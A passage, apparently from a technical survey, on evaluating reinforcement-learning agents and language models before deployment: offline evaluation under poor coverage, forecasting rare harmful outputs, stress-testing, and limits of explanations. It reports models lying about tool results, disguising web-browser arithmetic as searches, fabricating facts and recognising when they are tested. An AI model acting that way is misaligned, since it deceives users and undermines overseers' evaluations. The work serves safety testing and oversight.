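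Fitted Q evaluation needs only a moderate number of samples when completeness holds and coverage is good. But a larger network does not guarantee completeness. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that adding a single function to the set of candidates can destroy it.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, found a combination of conditions that does not include completeness. The data must be complete trajectories from a known behaviour policy and cover the states and actions of all policies, and every policy's Q-function must be a weighted sum of known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of trajectories that their proof requires is

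C⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error and C now applies to all policies. This avoids exponential growth, but with C = 10, 20 steps, ten features and an error of 1 it is still over 10¹⁷. The true requirement may be much smaller, since the proof shows only that this many are enough.

Engineers usually cannot check completeness because doing so requires knowing how the environment works. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested whether good features are enough in practice. The researchers trained agents on six simulated control tasks, took features from the last hidden layer of each agent's value network, and used two standard methods to evaluate the agent's final policy. The data always included a million samples from this target policy, to which they added samples from other policies.

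The added data generally made the estimates worse. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, values averaged about 337. One method's typical error was 14 with only the target policy's data, 33 after adding half a million samples of random behaviour, and 68 after adding two million. The researchers also added data from weaker policies and tested whether fitted Q evaluation could distinguish the target policy from each of them. In 19 of 24 cases, the error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies.

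Real deployments would usually be harder than these experiments. The researchers tuned a setting of each method using the true values, which nobody has before deployment, and at least 30% of the data came from the target policy. Because of that share, importance sampling with the right weights would have worked well here. Their analysis of fitted Q evaluation shows that the method can safely tolerate very little shift without completeness. At γ = 0.99, the average square of the features one step ahead may exceed that of the features in the data by only about 2% in any direction. The experiments used linear models on fixed features, whereas current methods also train the network that produces the features.

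### Robot data with too few failures

Evaluation with modern vision networks can be much more accurate if the data are suitable. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied fitted Q evaluation to robots that act on camera images, starting from a large pre-trained vision network. They tested it on four groups of ten simulated tasks, such as moving an object to a given place. For each task, the data contained 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by partly trained policies. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with the demonstrations alone.

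| Group of tasks | Error with demonstrations and policy attempts | Error with demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Object | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Goal | 2.3% | 23.1% |
| Long | 5.6% | 30.9% |

People who demonstrate a task mostly succeed, so the demonstrations contain few failures. The method learns from next states with high values at every backward step, so its estimates come out too high. The smaller data set also had a third fewer trajectories, which may explain part of the difference, but the missing failures are the more likely cause of such large errors. Video models that generate imagined attempts by the robot had the same problem with demonstrations alone, and their errors exceeded 100% in several groups.

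Deng and colleagues also evaluated a policy that moved at random and never succeeded. Its actions were unlike anything in the data, yet its estimated values in the Spatial group were about 0.18 to 0.25, similar to those of trained policies. Adding this policy to three trained ones lowered the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54 in that group and by 0.05 to 0.13 in the others. A second measure of ranking improved slightly in two of the four groups. An overseer who relied on the estimated values alone could still have approved a policy that always fails.

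Poor coverage can also make a policy look worse than it is. On another benchmark, a robot had to complete five tasks in a row. The estimated chance of completing the first task was 95%, close to the true figure of 96%. The estimated chance of completing all five was 54%, well below the true figure of 76%, because the data contained fewer of the situations in which the later tasks begin. An engineer therefore cannot correct for poor coverage by subtracting a fixed safety margin from the estimate.

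### Narrow intervals around a wrong value

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests reading a narrow confidence interval centred above the behaviour policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. This is reasonable if the interval is valid, but many intervals measure only how much an estimate would vary with a new sample of data. They leave out the error from a wrong model, which can be the same in every sample.

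In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) showed this for single-step decisions, such as which product to recommend. They used about 10,000 records from a fashion website to estimate the click rate of a second recommendation policy, whose true rate was 0.420%. The direct method, which predicts outcomes with a learned model, gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which missed the true value. The methods that use importance weights gave intervals that contained the true value but were about 20 times as wide. Their width of about 0.8 percentage points was nearly twice the click rate itself.

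The direct method's interval also missed the true value on a public data set about forest types, where the interval was 0.679 to 0.688 and the true value was 0.729. On simulated data, the method's error stayed at about 0.10 as the number of samples rose from 500 to 50,000. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that fits poorly where coverage is limited, and say that a richer model could reduce them. In the forest and simulated data, every action had some chance of being recorded, so coverage was thin at worst. If a state were absent from the data, engineers would have no outcomes that could show the model was wrong about it.

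### Bounds and worst cases

A simple response to poor coverage is to leave out the unsupported cases or limit their weights. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population under evaluation, which is a problem if those cases are the ones that matter. The overseer wanted to know about the second dock, so an estimate for the delivery robot that leaves out that dock would not help, even if it were accurate everywhere else in the building.

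Another option is to calculate every value that the data allow. Alif and colleagues did this for ICU-Sepsis. The worst that can happen after a rarely given treatment is death, so assuming death gives a lower bound on a policy's survival rate. The best is certain survival. If p is the chance that the policy uses at least one rarely given treatment before the episode ends, then

upper bound = lower bound + p × (best outcome − worst outcome).

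The recorded transitions determine p, because the data cover everything up to the first rarely given treatment. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a policy will leave the situations they know about, even where they can't estimate its value, as long as the environment stays the same.

The interval narrows under a stronger assumption, which Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". If rarely given treatments are no better than the average of the well-recorded treatments in the same state, the value under the benchmark's default rule is an upper bound. The table shows the results for four policies.

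| Policy | Chance of a rarely given treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound with no hidden benefit | Upper bound without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Policy learned with BCQ, a standard method | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

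One policy is certain to be better than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues applied this test to the policies that 20 learning methods produced. Among the pairs in which at least one policy used rarely given treatments, the test showed which policy was better in only 6.6% without assumptions. Assuming no hidden benefit raised the figure to 46.3%, but allowing for a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowered it to 24.9%. The data cannot show whether there is a hidden benefit.

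These bounds also treat the estimated effects of well-recorded treatments as exact. In simulators where the researchers knew the true effects, about one in ten of the comparisons that the test settled was wrong when they estimated those effects from limited data. Leaving important facts out of the state made this much worse, with 43.7% wrong when the records omitted a patient's diabetes. To account for the limited data, Alif and colleagues calculated intervals that hold with 95% confidence. With 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, these intervals covered 94% to 100% of the range of possible values and settled no comparisons.

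Distributionally robust evaluation finds the lowest value that a policy could have under any distribution within a chosen radius δ of the training distribution. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) uses it for a seller whose future customers may differ from past ones. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to an agent's long-run average reward, and treats the change from the behaviour policy's data to the target policy's as a distribution shift.

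The answer depends heavily on the radius δ. Suppose the robot reaches the first dock in 0.1% of training rounds, and the evaluator measures distance by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the robot reaches the dock in about 0.8% of rounds in the worst case. With a radius of 0.37 nats, this rises to 10%, as in the deployment example. The training data don't determine which radius is right. If the radius is too large, the worst case is uninformative. The pricing paper, for example, has to assume that its worst-case revenue is positive to exclude the trivial outcome in which nobody buys anything.

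With this measure of distance, the method also does not protect against states missing from the training data. A distribution that includes the second dock is infinitely far from data that exclude it, so no finite radius includes it. Other measures can allow such states, but the evaluator must then decide which new states are possible and how bad they could be.

Developers can sometimes avoid wide intervals by changing the policy instead of the estimator. On ICU-Sepsis, a version of the BCQ policy that uses only well-recorded treatments has a value of 0.803 whatever the other treatments do, while the unrestricted version's value could be anywhere from 0.705 to 0.838. This works when the agent's own choices take it outside the data, but not when a new delivery schedule starts the robot's rounds at the second dock. Someone then has to gather data there before release.

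## Estimating failure rates before release

Developers can gather such data by running the new agent before release. The agent then chooses its own actions, so nobody has to infer their effects from the records of another policy. But the developers still have to decide which states to run it in. They can draw the states from expected use, which gives a failure rate directly, or pick more dangerous ones and correct the result for that choice.

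### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried the direct approach on ChatGPT. OpenAI took users' conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, picked a user message at random and deleted everything after it. The model due for release then wrote the next reply. The remaining conversation is the state, and the new reply is the action.

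Another language model, with fixed instructions, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hateful text or help with violence, and the other nine concern the model's conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. A separate automated audit looks for misbehaviour not on the list. Once the model is in use, the same checks on new conversations give the actual rates.

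The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all since superseded, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They finalized those for GPT-5.4 after its release, because they had improved the procedure in the meantime, but before they looked at the actual rates. The data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

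Real openings also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model that can tell may behave differently. When a language model sorted records of GPT-5.2's behaviour into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

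### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways to forecast. One was OpenAI's existing test on "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the actual failure rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the test in seven (54%). Three of the test's six misses were in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict any change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test in 16.

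The other baseline assumed that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of a large change than for refining a rate that is already known.

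The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across three releases and all 20 categories, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and so even assuming that rates stay the same would produce a high correlation.

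The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that their audit would have discovered it before that release. That is one success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

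### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different conversations after the release, or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to the openings of conversations from its own deployment. If the rate of misbehavior differs between the regenerated and real replies, the cause must be the environment (or chance), since the model and the source of the openings are the same. The remaining error comes from the change in openings.

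Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, GPT-5.4's largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they have since corrected.

Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information.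 This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

The simulation also regenerates only one reply per conversation, and the preceding turns come from conversations with the old model, so the test leaves out states that the new model would reach through its own earlier mistakes. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but errors may build up more in long tasks with tools than in ordinary chats.

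Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They used 100,000 conversations for each new model. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore learn roughly which problems are common, but would often misjudge which of two models was safer.

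### One failure in ten million

Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of 10 million. A simulation of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

If the true failure rate is one in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million conversations that finds no failures would not show that the rate is that low. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For this test, the limit is three in a million, or 30 times the true rate. Developers would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

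Errors in the automated checks make this worse. If the checks wrongly flag one harmless reply in 100,000, a simulation of 1 million conversations will produce about ten false alarms and probably no real failure. In the audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed they would find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that basis, they could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations.

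### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request at first and comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore get information even from requests that have not yet caused a failure. They measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many replies to the request or, when the behaviour is one specific reply, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

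Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. The more requests developers test, the higher the largest value they find. Jones and colleagues forecast how this maximum will grow. They convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the riskiest requests the score is related to rarity by a straight line. If one request in n has a score above ψ, then

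ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Making n ten times as large shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, which multiplies it by two thirds. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase has the same effect, so the exponent falls to 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, even though a developer who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 test requests would probably have seen no failure.

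To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

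Most of these tests concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term from the instructions, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

### Starting where failures are likely

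Engineers can estimate the rate of rare accidents in fewer test rounds by sampling dangerous states more often, then weighting the results by how often those states normally occur. Suppose a delivery robot reaches the edge of a loading dock in one round out of 1,000 and drives off it on one visit in 100. It then has one accident in 100,000 rounds, so engineers would need about a million ordinary rounds to see ten accidents. If they instead start 1,000 rounds at the edge, they also see about ten. They then multiply the measured accident rate of 1% by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate of one in 100,000.

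This is importance sampling again, but the engineers choose how to collect the data, so the dangerous rounds are common and have small weights. The difficulty is that the engineers have to know where the danger is.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict it. Let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails from starting situation x, and p(x) the probability of that situation in normal use. If q(x) is its probability in the test, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when

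q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x).

Errors in the predicted f make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as the prediction is never zero where the agent could fail.

The network needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, and a well-trained agent provides very few. One agent in the study, which had to keep a simulated human body standing, fell in only one of every 110,000 episodes after training for 300,000. The researchers therefore trained the network on records of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median for five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

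| Task | One failure, random testing | One failure, with predictor | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the predictor found a failure 198 times faster in driving and 3,100 times faster in standing. It sped up estimates of the failure rate less, by factors of 14 and 34, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first one.

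The predictor also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between agents. When they compared 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so the results gave no basis for ranking those 36. With the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Making traffic more dangerous

Danger on the road often develops during a trip, so choosing the starting situation is not enough. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes simulated drivers trained to create danger for a self-driving car. At selected moments, the driver who poses the greatest threat becomes more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. An importance weight, with one ratio for every move, then corrects each test's result for this increase.

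The product of these ratios stays manageable over many steps, unlike in evaluations from old data, because most of the ratios are exactly 1. All the other drivers behave normally throughout, and the selected driver does so most of the time.

The rarity of crashes also made the drivers hard to train, since almost nothing in ordinary traffic shows how crashes happen. The researchers therefore removed every state in which a crash was not possible within a short time, such as one second. In one training task, this removed 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

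In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a two-lane motorway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the dangerous traffic as in normal traffic. They needed 91,000 tests in the dangerous traffic to estimate the normal crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The weighted results also gave similar frequencies for each type of crash to those found in over 200 million tests in normal traffic.

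The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each, so the method gave a speed-up of about 100,000 times, but nobody can check the track results by running 20 million ordinary drives.

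Such estimates require realistic traffic. A fixed list of difficult scenarios can expose failures, but *TeraSim* (2025) points out that it cannot give a crash rate, because the list does not reflect how often each scenario occurs. Ordinary driving records contain too few crashes to give one either. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), therefore make simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

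The framework ranks possible moves by multiplying how often human drivers make them by the chance that a crash follows. This resembles the loss contribution, which also multiplies frequency by consequences. But the chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving, because the self-driving car's own weaknesses are unknown before the test. If the car fails in a situation that people handle easily, the framework will not make that situation more common in the test.

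### Changing the model instead of the state

Developers can also keep the request the same and make the language model more likely to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift a model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful replies more common. They sample replies from the altered model and use importance weights to estimate the original model's failure rate. To keep the weights moderate, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or let the original model finish the reply.

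The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their results also show that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

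In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model to make a chosen event more common. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For simple events with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for retraining. But the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could determine independently. They also warn that the retrained model may learn only the easiest ways to fail. Other kinds of failure then appear rarely and with enormous weights, or not at all, so the estimate can be far too low even when the sample contains many failures.

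### What the methods assume about unseen states

All of these methods can measure rare failures only within the situations someone has supplied. Deployment simulation uses recent conversations. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will make requests that are missing from those conversations. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive versions of one product and do not show that the method would still work after such a large change in ability. Skewed sampling would not help either if the new ability could not cause harm in any conversation that starts from the old openings.

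Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. Angell and colleagues found that the risk can change greatly even when no one is trying to defeat the safeguards. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, and for one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They also used a random 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but a random split guarantees that both parts have the same distribution.

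Developers can also define the set of situations themselves. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by a fixed random procedure, which lets them compare models under identical conditions. They estimate the chance of an extremely long or repetitive reply by multiplying larger probabilities, such as the chance that a reply is fairly long and the chance that a fairly long reply is very long. The estimates changed considerably with the procedure for generating prompts, and the researchers say their results do not show how often such replies would occur in deployment.

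The predictor of Uesato and colleagues learns where the final agent will fail from the failures of weaker versions, so it depends on the agents failing in similar ways. If later training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low probability, and with a limited number of tests the estimated failure rate will then usually be too low. As a safeguard, the researchers suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the total number of tests, but random tests are unlikely to find a very rare failure.

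In the driving tests, the weighted estimate is correct on average if every situation that could lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in the test traffic, but it covers only situations the simulation can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and temporary changes such as roadworks for future research. Closed motorway lanes, which led Waymo to recall its whole fleet, would not have appeared in such a test.

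## How explanations depend on the data they were built from

Tests cannot cover every situation, so overseers also want to understand how an agent chooses its actions, hoping to predict what it will do in untested states. Almost every method for explaining an agent builds its explanation from a set of example states or checks it against one. These states, together with how often each occurs, are the explanation's reference distribution, and they usually come from training. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does or computes. Researchers normally measure it as an average over the reference distribution, so it can be lower in deployment.

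### Where the reference distribution enters

The reference distribution determines which scenes can appear in a summary of critical states. Suppose an engineer records 50 of the delivery robot's training rounds, and a program picks the scenes where the choice of action matters most. The dock edge would rank near the top if it were recorded, but the robot reaches it in only 0.1% of training rounds. The chance that the recordings contain it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 50 rounds from deployment, where the robot reaches the edge in 10% of rounds, the chance would be over 99%.

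Researchers often label a neuron, one of the small units in a network, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the label depends on which inputs they search. If a neuron responds to both yellow floor markings and open dock gates, but the training images show no open gates, it will seem to detect only yellow markings. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that such methods can lead to illusory conclusions, citing a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and others on the language model BERT.

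Another approach is to replace part of the network with something simpler that behaves almost the same on sample data, and then study the simpler version. The sample affects which details the simpler version keeps.

### Shapley values for agents

Shapley values depend on the data in a less obvious way. They divide a result among the features of a state, such as the robot's location or whether a gate is open. Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out credit in a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties form a majority, so each party has a Shapley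 value of 1/3.

For an agent, the features are the players. If v(C) is the result when only the features in the set C are known, the contribution of feature i is the average of

v(C with i added) − v(C),

where C is the set of features that come before i in a random order.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) distinguishes three results to explain: the probability of an action, the return that the agent achieves, and an estimate of that return. The choice of result can greatly change which features appear important. In one example, a game of noughts and crosses, the agent must block its opponent's line or lose. The opponent's two marks contribute most to the return, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. They contribute nothing to the estimated return, which is always zero because the agent plays perfectly and draws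 from every position it reaches. An overseer who looked only at explanations of the estimate would not see that this state is critical.

A policy normally receives all the features, so someone has to decide how it would act without some of them. Beechey and colleagues average its action probabilities over the states that the agent usually visits and that match the known features:

v(C) = Σ p^π(s′ | known features) π(a | s′)

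The reference distribution is p^π, which describes how often the agent is in each state. When no features are known, v is the average over all the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues criticise an earlier study of traffic-signal control for not specifying this distribution.

In their example, a car follows road signs that each give a direction and a distance. On its usual route, it meets "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles" equally often. At the "right, 10 miles" sign, it turns right with probability 1, compared with an average of 0.5. The car uses only the direction, but the method splits the difference of 0.5 into 0.25 for the direction and 0.25 for the distance, because either one is enough to tell the signs apart on this route.

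If the car moves to a region where all four combinations of these directions and distances are equally common, the same calculation gives 0.5 for the direction and zero for the distance, even though the car's policy has not changed. The car would turn left at a sign reading "left, 10 miles", but an overseer who had seen only the original explanation might have expected the sign to confuse it.

Contributions can change in size without changing sign. In a dice game, also from the 2025 paper, the player may re-roll either, both or neither of two dice. After each move, the game ends with probability 0.5 and pays 1 point if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy generally keeps fives and sixes, so high rolls are more common than by chance. For a roll of 3 and 6, the predicted return is 0.67. The table shows how much each die contributes to this prediction under the player's distribution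 of states, and under one where all 36 rolls are equally likely.

| Reference distribution | Average prediction | Contribution of the 3 | Contribution of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the player visits | 0.66 | −0.22 | +0.23 |
| All rolls equally likely | 0.55 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction for this roll and the average prediction. That difference is about 0.01 in the top row and 0.12 in the bottom row. Both rows are correct, but they compare the roll with different alternatives.

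A feature's contribution can depend on a single state the agent never visits. In a small maze from the 2023 paper, the agent must move east in one cell and north in all the others. Beechey and colleagues found that, in the east-moving cell, knowing the column contributes exactly twice as much to performance as knowing the row. The column identifies this cell because an optimal agent never enters the other cell in that column. If new starting positions put the agent in both cells equally often, an agent that knew only the column would move east just half the time.

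Averaging the contributions over many states does not remove this dependence. Beechey and colleagues proved in the 2025 paper that each feature's contributions to behaviour, and to estimated return, average zero over the states the agent visits. An overseer who wants an informative average has to use a different set of states, and the result will depend on which set they choose.

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute in large environments. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate them. They prove that an ideal network would recover the exact values, but the proof covers only states the agent has some chance of visiting. They also tried to explain an agent using data from its earlier versions, in a code-breaking game with 53 states. The estimates were less accurate than with new data from the final agent.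 Weighting each recorded state by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action reduced the error, but it remained higher than with new data. That ratio does not correct for differences in how often the two policies visit each state, which would require the density ratio of the states.

### Right on average and wrong at the dock

The general worry about explanations built from training data can be stated as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

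- Measured faithfulness is an average over the reference distribution.
- Deployment gives more weight to some states that were rare in that distribution.
- Those states may be where the stakes are highest.
- An explanation can therefore have high measured faithfulness and still be wrong where it matters most.

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the robot's action in 99% of its training decisions but is always wrong at the dock edge. In the earlier example of 1,000 delivery rounds, the dock edge accounted for one of 1,001 training decisions, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the explanation's training errors. In deployment, 100 of 1,100 decisions are at the dock edge, so the explanation's overall accuracy falls to about 90%, and it is wrong on every visit to the state that accounts for 64% of the robot's loss.

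Spot checks are unlikely to make the problem obvious. In 1,000 randomly chosen training decisions, a reviewer would find about ten errors, and there is a 37% chance that none of the decisions would be at the dock. Checking the dock separately works much better. If the explanation is right in each of 60 independent examples from the dock, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 5%. A random sample would need about 60,000 training decisions to include 60 from the dock.

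Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version of the argument. Let g be the extra loss from predicting with the explanation instead of the true model. On the training distribution, the average of g is within ε₀ of zero, but within some region A it is at least δ. The deployment distribution is a mixture that draws from A with probability λ and from the training distribution otherwise. The average extra loss in deployment is then at least

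−(1 − λ)ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀.

With ε₀ = 0.01, δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is at least 0.09.

Li's theorem concerns how well an explanation matches the true relationship in the data, whereas faithfulness here means agreement with an agent. The theorem still applies if the agent's actions are treated as the correct answers. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the explanation can never do better than the agent, so the extra loss is at least λδ, or 0.1 in this example.

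The shift in the theorem is small by one common measure, since no event's probability changes by more than λ. But a region that made up 0.1% of training can become 100 times as common while λ stays below 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the region A exists. A large network can behave in a simple way, so Li's claim that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs is too strong. If the robot stops at every dock edge, a one-line explanation of what it does there is exactly right. The theorem also does not establish whether deployment will move towards A or away from it.

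Li's experiments test a proposed remedy in which language models write many explanations of the same data and the method keeps the claims that most of the explanations share. On records from a live-streaming platform, predictions of whether users would click were 77.1% accurate when guided by the combined explanation. Accuracy was 76.7% when the test data came from a later period and 75.3% for users with no history, which suggests that the method can handle ordinary changes. The experiments do not test the theorem itself, because Li did not look for the cases where the explanation was wrong and make them more common, as the theorem requires. Combining explanations helps when they are wrong in different places, but explanations drawn from the same records will share the gaps in those records.

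### Whether rare states are the dangerous ones

Not every shift between training and deployment makes an explanation less faithful. If only the rewards change, the robot visits the same states and takes the same actions, so an explanation of its behaviour is exactly as faithful as before. Other shifts may move the robot towards states that the explanation covers well.

Training tends to make dangerous states rare, because an agent that learns to avoid low returns also learns to avoid the states that lead to them. Recordings of a skilled agent therefore contain little about these states, but a shift may push the agent back into them. A state can also be rare without being high-stakes.

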